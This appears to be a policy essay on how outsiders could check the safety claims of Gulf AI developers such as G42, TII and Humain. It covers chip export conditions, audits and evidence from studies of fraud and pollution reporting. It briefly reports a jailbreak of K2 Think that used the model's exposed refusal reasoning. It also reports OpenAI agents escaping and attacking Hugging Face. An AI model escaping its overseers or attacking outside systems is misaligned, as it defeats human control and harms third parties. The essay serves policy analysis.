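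K2 Think had the worst reception. Within hours of its release in September 2025, the security company Adversa AI got around its safeguards. The model displayed its reasoning, including the rules behind each refusal, so an attacker could use one failed attempt to improve the next. Researchers at ETH Zurich then disputed the developers' claims about the model's mathematical ability. They found that about half the problems in one test were also in the training data, and that the developers had compared K2 Think's best of several attempts with single attempts by its rivals. In a fairer comparison, it did slightly worse than other open models of similar size.

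This is the clearest case of outsiders catching a Gulf developer in a misleading claim about a model, and they did it within days. But the claim was about mathematics, not safety. None of these tests showed whether a model had reached a threshold like the one G42 set for biological weapons, although models this weak were unlikely to have reached it.

Humain-m3 is based on MiniMax-M3, which is already public. If Humain releases its model's weights as planned, testers could give both models the same dangerous requests in Arabic and English to see whether Humain's additional training made the model safer or damaged its original safeguards.

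Open weights are least useful for the models that matter most. G42's framework mentions open release only at its lowest security level, so if the company follows it, outsiders will never be able to download a model that G42 considers dangerous. They also can't see models that a developer has finished but not released, uses only internally, or supplies only to a government. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models inside the company, so testing OpenAI's released models would not have revealed that the agents had escaped.

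Testers also can't find out what a developer knew. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were getting out. Evidence for such a claim has to come from internal records or people who were there. A Falcon model's weights would look the same whether TII's evaluators had objected to its release or approved it.

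## What could stand in for the missing checks?

A foreign government or business partner can stand in for a missing domestic check. The US government and Microsoft already have ways to look inside G42's data centres because the company needs American chips and cloud software. Export officials and Microsoft can investigate the company and penalise it heavily, but so far they have mostly looked for missing chips and Chinese users, not dangerous models.

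### Conditions on chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which foreign buyers need a licence for advanced AI chips. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't list them. People familiar with the wider agreements told Bloomberg that those agreements included terms to keep technology away from hostile countries. They declined to describe the conditions on the chips themselves, according to the version of the story carried by The Edge Singapore.

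In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require logs that officials could audit, and give the United States a right to inspect. In the Saudi talks, negotiators discussed where Humain would store the chips, who could use them and which network they would join, according to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech in Bid for US Chips* (2025) reported that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, also promised never to buy Huawei equipment.

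None of the publicly known terms covers what a model trained on the chips can do. If G42 used them to train a model that reached the company's biological threshold, and then released it anyway, it could still comply with the known terms on where the chips are kept and who uses them. An unpublished condition could cover this, but the department described the requirements only as security and reporting. Chavez adds that even the standard American programme for approving trusted foreign data centres wouldn't necessarily show officials how anyone trains or deploys models there.

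The public would also learn little from an inspection, because American law generally keeps export licence records confidential. But BIS can refuse the next shipment, which is a stronger sanction than anything a newspaper or watchdog can impose. G42 has already removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies to stay on good terms with Washington.

### G42's plan to track its chips

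In February 2026 G42 announced plans to build an "assurance framework" for monitoring American chips, separate from its Frontier AI Safety Framework. The new framework would continuously verify where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, and would use cryptography to track how much computing each cluster does. The chips would run in what G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment, which has screened staff, access controls and continuous logging.

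Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was accessing G42's clusters improperly. He also called it a voluntary pilot, Combs (2026) reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. After the US and UAE governments met in late March, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" this part of the plan, according to a State Department statement in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

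G42's announcement doesn't mention testing models, but its monitoring could help officials identify which models to test. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that sensors in G42's data centres can detect changes in computing activity, which might reveal that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. But G42 itself currently monitors the data, and the published plan doesn't require it to report its own large training runs.

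### The July 2026 change

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for advanced chips going to G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and UAE government agencies. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also gives licence-free access to eight American companies operating in the UAE, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. TII may qualify as a government agency, but the rule excludes state-owned corporations and bodies that merely receive government grants. Humain still needs licences because the change doesn't apply to Saudi Arabia.

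The new rule has no condition on the safety of models. Other export controls still apply, including a ban on supplying goods without a licence to anyone the exporter knows will use them to make biological weapons. But that ban depends on the buyer's purpose, so it wouldn't stop Nvidia from selling chips to a company that trains a general-purpose model and fails to notice, or ignores, that the model could help a terrorist.

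G42 also appears to no longer be bound by the earlier security conditions. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argued that the change removed them and left Washington with less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. Core42's chief executive disagrees, saying that the new status improves security and that some of the commentary was inaccurate (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). G42 may well keep its controls because it wants to stay on the approved list, but it could relax voluntary controls more easily than licence conditions.

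The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply for approval, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the application. BIS will consider American national security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record of compliance. The deadline gives Washington another chance to set conditions. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as 10 April and notes that the current approval covers chips but not the military and other sensitive goods that the UAE government can now buy more easily.

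### Microsoft's assurance agreement

Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with a binding contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the parties are the two companies, though both governments contributed to the negotiations. According to Chavez, the main known terms require G42 to comply with American export law, raise its security standards, check who its customers are and exclude Chinese entities. They also call for a joint committee to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, it can face financial penalties, and Microsoft can take the dispute to arbitration in London. TNW reports that Microsoft also has the right to audit how G42 uses its technology.

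This agreement is the best existing model for a substitute check because it combines access, regular reviews and a sanction that doesn't depend on an Emirati court. But the companies haven't published its text. When they announced the deal, they said the agreement would support responsible AI and promised to follow the relevant laws, so it may cover how G42 develops models. No known term requires a dangerous-capability test.

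The agreement is also narrow. Chavez concludes that it seems to cover only the parts of G42's data centres where Microsoft runs its Azure cloud. The first Jais model was trained on Cerebras machines, so a successor trained in the same way might fall outside the agreement. Arbitration in London is normally private, so Microsoft could discover a breach, win its case and collect a penalty without the public hearing about it.

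Other foreign partners could ask for similar terms. OpenAI will use Stargate UAE, Amazon is building an "AI Zone" with Humain, and an unnamed American customer is taking most of Humain's latest Nvidia expansion. As of October 2025, none of the Humain partnerships Chavez examined had a publicly known equivalent of Microsoft's agreement. Customers that rent computing power want to protect their own data and models, and may see no reason to ask how Humain tests Arabic models they don't use.

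### Declarations and alliances

The UAE and Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, in which governments agreed that developers of frontier AI have a special responsibility to test it for safety. They also joined the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in 2024. According to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), the UAE has since signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other countries, including Qatar but not Saudi Arabia.

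Declarations like these rarely let one government inspect another's developers, but they do give diplomats something to ask about. British officials could point out that the UAE agreed in 2023 that frontier developers should test their models, and ask why the state-owned TII hasn't published the framework it promised. The UAE could decline to answer, and the British public might never learn that officials had asked.

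Industry alliances are an even weaker substitute. In July 2026, G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Nvidia has useful technical knowledge, but it also hopes to sell G42 many chips.

### Why partners may not press

Foreign governments and companies may also hold back because they want Gulf money. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the chip rules, the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to match its own AI expansion with investments in American data centres, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Just Security reports that Commerce had approved the November 2025 exports only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges. Washington therefore used its control over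 chips to win concessions from the UAE, but it asked for money and distance from China.

Western developers have similar incentives. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is also a partner in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States and set up a fund for data centres with Microsoft and others, as CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes. Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024. Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. These minority stakes don't let the investors run the companies, but a company that needs to raise money again has a reason not to embarrass those investors.

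Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed this problem in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He wrote that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators, but that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He also acknowledged that the hope of future investment could give the investors soft power over the company. His plan was to accept the money without conditions and refuse any unacceptable requests the investors made later. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company had kept to such a plan, because soft power usually works by discouraging people from raising questions, which is hard to see from outside.

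Chavez makes the same point about American companies generally, warning that they might act differently on governance or human rights to keep their access to Gulf funding and markets. The more realistic worry is that Microsoft or OpenAI would have little to gain by raising concerns about G42's safety record, not that an investor would tell them to ignore it, since there is no public evidence of an investor telling any American company to do so.

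### What a developer could do itself

A Gulf developer that wanted outsiders to trust its framework could give some of them power over it. As an easy first step, G42 could publish a marked-up copy showing the changes in each new version of its framework and send it to an outside archive. That would take an afternoon and prevent unannounced changes, but it wouldn't show whether G42 followed the rules.

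**A published audit** could be one substitute. G42 already promises annual external reviews, so it would mainly have to change who controls them. Microsoft and the other foreign investors could appoint the auditor for a fixed term, with the fees paid in advance into an account that G42 couldn't control. The auditor would have the right to see test records, interview staff and publish its findings by a set date, leaving out only dangerous details and genuine trade secrets. If G42 ended the contract early, the auditor could publish its reasons. British law requires an auditor who leaves a listed company to give reasons. G42 would still be paying for the audit, and paid auditors in other industries haven't always been reliable, but an auditor that G42 couldn't dismiss would have less to lose by criticising it.

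**Testing by a foreign government institute** would find dangerous abilities better than a review of documents would. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. G42 could invite either institute to do the same, perhaps with testers working in Abu Dhabi on computers disconnected from outside networks, so that the model's weights never left the building. The institutes can't stop a release, but if G42 agreed in advance to let them publish, it couldn't easily release a model that had failed their tests.

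**A reporting channel under foreign law** would need more than a London phone number, because an engineer who calls it from Abu Dhabi is still subject to Emirati criminal law. G42 could employ its evaluators through a British company, let them work in Britain and keep copies of their test records there. British whistleblower law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, if they reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger can be in another country and need not break any law. The law also voids any contract term that would stop a protected disclosure. Evaluators with families in the UAE might still keep quiet.

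**Contracts with customers** could add a financial penalty. G42 has worked with the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools. In such a contract, G42 could guarantee that it had followed its safety framework, let the bank check once a year, and agree to pay a fixed sum if the guarantee was false. English courts generally enforce such sums unless they are out of all proportion to the interest they protect. A contract under English law can also let a named outsider, such as an auditor, enforce one of its terms. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both joined the New York Convention, under which national courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, so a customer that won an arbitration in London or New York could seek to enforce the award against G42's assets at home. The contract would need a clause allowing publication of the result, and a state-owned developer should expressly give up its immunity.

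All of these arrangements would require G42, TII, MBZUAI or Humain to give up some control, which is why outsiders could trust them. If a developer could cancel an arrangement when it became inconvenient, outsiders would again have only its promise to rely on.

### A safety clause in a chip licence

No Gulf developer has to volunteer if BIS makes outside testing a condition of buying chips. There is a precedent for basing export rules on the size of a training run. An American rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded before it took effect, would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. A safety clause could use the same number:

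| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Which models? | Any model the buyer trains with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on any hardware, including the training of a model it started from |
| When? | Before release, and before wide use inside the company |
| Who tests? | The American or British government institute, or a non-profit approved by both |
| For what? | Serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, in English and the model's other main languages, after removing its refusals |
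| Who sees the result? | BIS, the buyer's home government and its full board see everything; the public gets a short summary within 30 days |
| What if the model fails? | No release until the testers confirm that stronger safeguards work |
| What if the buyer ignores the result? | BIS stops new chips and takes a penalty from money the buyer has set aside |

Suppose G42 trains a large successor to Jais on the 35,000 chips that Commerce approved in 2025. At roughly 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second per chip, the run would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 33 days, or roughly 28 million chip-hours. G42 would have to report the run, and BIS could check through G42's monitoring system, because a job that size would be very hard to hide in accurate logs.

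The testers then find that the model has reached G42's biological threshold. G42 adds filters and monitoring, and the testers try to get around them. If the safeguards pass, G42 can offer the model through its own servers. It can't release the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. The public summary names the model, states that it reached the biological threshold, and lists the safeguards G42 added and whether they passed. It doesn't describe how to get dangerous answers.

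If G42 releases the model anyway, BIS can block the company's next shipment. The bureau imposed harsher terms on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, when it cut ZTE off from American suppliers for breaking an earlier settlement. ZTE had to stop its main operations. To resume business, it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accept a compliance team chosen by BIS for ten years. That case concerned sales to Iran and North Korea and false statements to officials, but it shows that BIS can place a team of its choosing inside a foreign company.

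The clause would have gaps. Officials can't easily take back chips that G42 already has, and nobody can recall weights after release. Training methods also keep improving, so a model could become dangerous with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS would have to lower the threshold regularly, or also require tests for any model that scores above a set level on public benchmarks. The clause also has to apply to the company rather than to particular chips, because G42 could otherwise train the model on different hardware or in another country. Semafor noted in 2025 that G42 was the largest customer of Cerebras and was building computing capacity in the United States.

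Humain's next licence would be the simplest place to try this. For G42, BIS could add the clause to any approval that follows the April 2027 deadline. If G42 becomes an American company instead, American courts and regulators would have authority over more of its conduct, but none of them currently requires this kind of test before a release.

### Sovereignty and rival suppliers

The UAE could reasonably object that the clause lets foreign officials decide which models its companies may release. The United States would not give Emirati officials that power over OpenAI, and the eight American companies on the July list can buy the same chips without passing a safety test. Semafor reports that the UAE already saw an American law on access to data held abroad as a threat to its sovereignty. Saudi negotiators accepted some safeguards on their chips and rejected others, according to Al Majalla.

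The clause might also drive the developers away. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could offer chips and ask fewer questions about safety, and Chavez warns that Chinese companies won't wait while Washington designs elaborate rules. If G42 switched, the United States could lose the monitoring it has now, and outsiders still wouldn't test the model.

The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but BIS could answer it by applying the clause to every company that trains a large model on chips in the UAE, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. UAE officials could observe the tests and see the full results. A few weeks of testing for an occasional very large model would also be a small intrusion compared with what G42 has already accepted. The company gave up Huawei equipment, bars Chinese nationals from working in its data centres and has discussed selling a majority stake to Americans.

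The threat to buy Chinese chips is more serious in the long run than in April 2027. G42 is building its largest campus around Nvidia hardware and American customers, and switching would put both at risk. That gives Washington considerable leverage now, but the leverage will shrink each year as Chinese chips improve. A modest clause agreed soon would therefore be more useful than a perfect one agreed in 2030.

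Washington may be the larger obstacle, since it has shown little sign of wanting such a clause. It is still willing to restrict chip sales for other reasons. In November 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described a new rule that limits sales to outside companies' data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

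## What do other fields show about promises without scrutiny?

METR lists twelve safety frameworks, and only G42's comes from the Gulf. That is far too few to test statistically whether companies break their frameworks more often without outside checks. Economists have studied similar problems in fields with much more data, including corporate fraud, pollution and official growth figures. Their results mostly support the worry about missing checks, although some of the worst reporting was in a democracy and some of the best improvements were in an autocracy.

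### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, asked who first brought large American frauds to light. They collected shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed the ones that looked frivolous, which left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because the companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing.

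The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the problem to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. In 64 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a crisis. The table covers the other 152 cases and adds the situation at the Gulf developers.

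| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Position at the Gulf developers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Little legal protection and a risk of prosecution |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | None, because the developers have no publicly traded shares |
| Financial analysts | About 14% | Little reason to study an unlisted company |
| Journalists | 13% | Foreign reporters investigate money and ownership |
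| Industry regulators | 13% | The officials who set AI policy also lead the developers |
| Auditors | 10.5% | G42 has promised annual reviews |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator | 7% | No close equivalent for unlisted developers |
| Shareholders | 3% | Microsoft and a few others at G42 |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% | Local courts order little disclosure |

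Employees, journalists and industry regulators together revealed 43 per cent of the frauds, and all three are weak checks on a Gulf developer. Someone else might have found the same frauds later without them. But no group revealed more than 17 per cent, so a country can't replace the whole system by copying one part of it. Dyck and colleagues make this point about countries that import American class actions or a regulator like the SEC.

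Employees who expose fraud often face retaliation, even in the United States. Among those who gave their names, 82 per cent said that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened their protection against dismissal, but the share of fraud cases that employees revealed fell from 18 to 13 per cent afterwards. Financial rewards seem to have worked better. People who report fraud against the government can claim 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where employees revealed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. California's SB 53 protects AI employees from retaliation but offers no such reward, so it may produce fewer reports than its supporters hope.

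Journalists concentrated on the biggest cases. Journalists' share rises from 13 to 24 per cent when each fraud is weighted by the resulting fines and settlements. This pattern would help explain why reporters have pursued OpenAI's test results but shown little interest in those for Jais.

The study includes only frauds that somebody discovered. In a later paper, the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. They based the estimate on the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which put its former clients under unusual scrutiny. The American system therefore seems to miss most corporate frauds, even though investors who lose money have a reason to ask questions. A skipped safety test may cause no loss, so outsiders may have less reason to investigate it.

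### Do companies and governments report honestly when few people check?

A company can publish only true statements and still mislead people by leaving out the important ones. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied how 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries reported their effects on the environment between 2004 and 2007. They wanted to know what stops a company from disclosing its fairly harmless effects and keeping quiet about the serious ones. Their measure compares two shares:

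selective disclosure = share of its types of impact that a company reports − share of its total environmental damage that those types cause

Suppose a company has ten types of impact and reports eight, but those eight cause only 30 per cent of the damage. Its score is the share of impact types it reports minus the share of damage they cause, or 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. A company that reports everything or nothing scores zero, because the score measures only how misleading a company's reports are.

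Companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny and to global norms. Scrutiny therefore seems to matter most for the companies that do the most damage. But countries with active campaigners and reporters also differ from others in wealth, law and industry, and some of the pattern may come from those differences.

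G42's October 2025 report resembles selective disclosure. It gives figures for staff training and digitised pages but none for dangerous abilities, though its models may have been too weak to produce a worrying result. Scrutiny hasn't ended selective disclosure elsewhere. Zhu found that AI companies, nearly all of them outside the Gulf, were less likely to announce clearly that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one.

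In a summary of their study, *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), Marquis and his co-authors suggest that disclosure programmes adjust their requirements to the institutions around each company. The organisers of an AI safety index could do this by asking a developer for more evidence when its local press and courts can't check its answers.

The best evidence on autocracies concerns economic growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official figures with satellite records of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, notes in its account of the study that governments can hardly manipulate this light.

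The comparison depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when night-time light rises by 1 per cent. As an invented example, suppose light grows by 10 per cent in both a democracy and an autocracy. If the democracy reports 3 per cent economic growth and the autocracy reports 4 per cent, their elasticities are 0.3 and 0.4. Martinez found a gap in this direction across many countries and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent of its true rate, so true growth of 3 per cent would be reported as roughly 4 per cent.

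In an April 2018 draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, Martinez tested whether autocracies produce less light for the same reported growth because their economies are different. None of the factors tested, which were economic structure, the quality of statistical offices, urbanisation and electrification, explained the gap. Differences between economies also wouldn't easily explain why the gap was larger when a government had more reason to exaggerate, such as before an election, in a year of low growth, or after the country had become ineligible for foreign aid.

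Martinez told VOA (2022), the American state broadcaster, that democratic governments are more honest because reporters examine the numbers, opposition politicians ask questions in the legislature, and people can file freedom of information requests. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no legal opposition parties, and reporters there can go to prison for contradicting an official announcement.

An average for all autocracies doesn't show that any particular government lies. In 2017 three other economists, also using night-time light, concluded that China's official growth figures might be too low. The method probably works poorly in the Gulf, where oil raises income without adding much light. Statistical offices produce growth figures, and a private company such as G42 may behave differently, especially if it needs foreign partners to trust it. The study of autocracies is more relevant to TII,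 a government laboratory, though growth figures are still a different kind of report from those a laboratory makes.

### Can foreign newspapers make a company change course?

In Russia between 1999 and 2002, managers or dominant owners often diluted minority shareholders' stakes or moved assets out of the company, and the shareholders had little hope of help from Russian courts. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) studied whether British and American newspapers could help instead. They followed Hermitage, an investment fund that researched abuses at companies it partly owned and took the stories to foreign reporters.

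The fund's lobbying increased coverage in the foreign press, and the coverage made companies more likely to reverse the abuse. Simply comparing cases with more and less coverage could be misleading, because reporters might prefer cases that were about to be resolved anyway. The researchers therefore used the fund's holdings at the start of the period. The fund had chosen these shares before the abuses in the study, and it had more reason to publicise abuses at those companies. If those abuses got more coverage and were reversed more often, the coverage probably contributed.

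The fund may also have put pressure on those companies in other ways, for example by complaining to regulators or voting its shares. If so, the method would overstate the newspapers' effect. Even so, the study is good evidence that publicity abroad can partly replace a missing check at home, at least for a company that wants foreign investors.

Press exposure had mixed results in the two Gulf scandals. Apple and Google removed ToTok after American reporters called it a spying tool, but the World Liberty story has not undone Sheikh Tahnoon's investment. Neither case had a shareholder like Hermitage, which stood to gain from a correction and could pay for months of research. Microsoft owns part of G42, but it has more to lose than to gain by taking a complaint about G42's safety tests to a newspaper.

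Later events in Russia also show how a government can end this kind of scrutiny. In November 2005 Russia refused entry to Bill Browder, Hermitage's co-founder. Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had investigated an alleged fraud involving the fund's companies, died in a Moscow jail in 2009. Foreign newspapers could still publish, but collecting the evidence had become far more dangerous for people in Russia.

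### Do auditors tell the truth if the company can't choose them?

G42 has promised annual external reviews, and their value may depend on who picks the reviewer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on the audits of 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

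Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for a false report. Yet the average price of an audit was about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly put about half the plants under a new system with four changes:

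- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the normal system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups. The most striking results were for particles in chimney smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The table shows how many readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

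| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the normal system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent, to between 5 and 6 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

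The plants also polluted less, but the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest ones. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. Other plants had less to fear from an honest report, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Similarly, the public could learn a great deal from an honest audit of G42, but little might change inside the company unless a bad result had consequences for it.

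Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one mattered. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but that comparison wasn't randomized. The experiment lasted only two years, and they note that auditors might eventually have colluded with the people checking them. They later reported that in a parallel experiment in Gujarat, doubling government inspections had only slightly improved compliance, which suggests that more visits alone aren't enough.

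India is a democracy with an active press, and a court had ordered these audits, but the plants still got the results they paid for. So the problem with an auditor hired by G42 is not unique to autocracies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a similar incentive in America. Half the auditors who revealed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with around 15 per cent of those whose client's fraud came out another way. An auditor chosen by G42's foreign investors and paid in advance would avoid part of this problem. Copying the rest of the Gujarat system would require a second team to repeat some of the auditor's tests without warning.

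### Can an autocracy report honestly on itself?

China's experience with air pollution suggests that an autocracy can expose false reporting by its own officials if its leaders want accurate figures. City officials were responsible for reporting pollution to the central government, which gave them a reason to understate it. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), automatic monitoring that began in 2014 revealed how much they had under-reported.

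Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, measured how reported pollution changed when cities automated their monitoring. Cities did this on different days, so the researchers could look for a sudden jump around each date. Actual pollution doesn't normally jump on the day a new monitor is switched on. Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10, a category of small airborne particles, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about a quarter too low.

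In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. After automation, more people searched online for face masks and air filters. They had apparently been protecting themselves less than they would have with accurate information.

Automatic instruments don't remove the motive to cheat. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed gauze into monitoring equipment, and a court jailed several of them the following year. The central government could catch and punish city officials because it had power over them and wanted to know the truth.

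Gulf rulers might also want the truth. Sheikh Tahnoon has good reasons to learn whether a G42 model could help someone make a biological weapon, and he could order his staff to measure that risk properly. But the Chinese reform mainly helped leaders supervise their subordinates, and it didn't give anyone outside the government power over those leaders. If Sheikh Tahnoon wanted to release a model despite a bad result, better measurement inside G42 wouldn't stop him.

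### What outsiders can't measure in an AI model

In several of these studies, researchers had an independent measurement to compare with the official one. A satellite can photograph a country without its permission, and an engineer can take a second sample from the same chimney. Outsiders have no similar way to check G42's tests of an unreleased model. G42's planned chip monitoring might reveal that a large training run had taken place, but not what the model could do. Finding that out would require access to the model or the test records.

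Even if outsiders could test G42's models, their results would be harder to compare with G42's own than smoke readings were in Gujarat. Competent engineers who sample the same smoke should get similar readings, but two teams that test a model for biological weapons abilities may get very different results because one worked harder to remove the model's refusals or gave it better tools. A gap between G42's result and an outside tester's could mean that G42 had lied, or only that its evaluators were less skilled. The comparison would be harder still for G42's cyber threshold, which is loosely worded and has no figure like Gujarat's 150 milligrams.

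AI developers also produce far fewer results to examine. Duflo and her co-authors had more than 13,000 pollution readings from audit reports, enough to reveal a suspicious cluster just below the limit. A developer may train only one large model a year, and a single result just below a threshold is weak evidence of manipulation.

The Gulf developers may also have less reason to cheat for now. Gujarat's plants could save money by polluting, and Chinese city officials could look better by hiding pollution. The Gulf developers' own models are so far behind the frontier that they would probably lose nothing from an honest test. The evidence from other fields will become more relevant if one of these developers trains a model that is valuable to release and close to a threshold.

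Open-weight models, such as Falcon and Jais, are the main exception to the measurement problem. If TII or G42 published its own dangerous-capability results for one of them, outside testers could check those results much as the engineers checked the auditors in Gujarat.

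## Does a safety framework mean less without outside checks?

A safety framework can mean less because it promises less, because the company is freer to break it, or because it is a poorer guide to what the company will do. A lack of outside checks affects each of these differently, and it doesn't necessarily make the framework promise less.

### What the text promises

G42's framework is one of the stronger ones on paper, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score of any company for promising external audits. On 16 of their 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five they considered most advanced (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that companies behind the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they write, so they can more easily make ambitious promises. These companies may instead be better at some parts of governance.

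Outside checks may weaken a framework's wording. When a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove any commitment it might fail to meet. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. This is only one case, but it shows why readers can't use a ranking of framework texts to judge which company is more likely to keep its word.

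### What the company is free to break

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework (Business and Professions Code section 22757.15). No UAE law lets the government fine G42 for breaking its framework, so in this sense G42's framework means less, whatever the company's intentions.

The difference is smaller than it first appears, though. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking a promise in its current framework, but the company can remove the promise without penalty if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

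### Why publication might tell outsiders less

It is harder to judge whether G42's framework is a poorer guide to the company's conduct. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem between countries, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI against them. The paper defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the country will keep. A country can make its commitment more credible with a costly signal, which is an action whose drawbacks would be too great for a country that didn't mean it.

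Publishing a framework costs very little. It becomes expensive for an insincere developer only if somebody might catch the developer breaking it and make it pay. The argument that missing checks matter therefore runs as follows:

1. An insincere developer publishes a framework if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. Its expected loss is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty.
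2. Outside checks raise both the chance of detection and the penalty.
3. Gulf developers face weaker outside checks.
4. More insincere developers will therefore publish in the Gulf, and outsiders will catch fewer of them afterwards. Both the publication of a framework and a later lack of scandal tell an observer less.

Suppose a framework would bring an insincere developer $10 million in extra business, and exposure would cost it $30 million. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the expected loss is $15 million, so the developer doesn't publish the framework. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so it does publish.

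### A worked example

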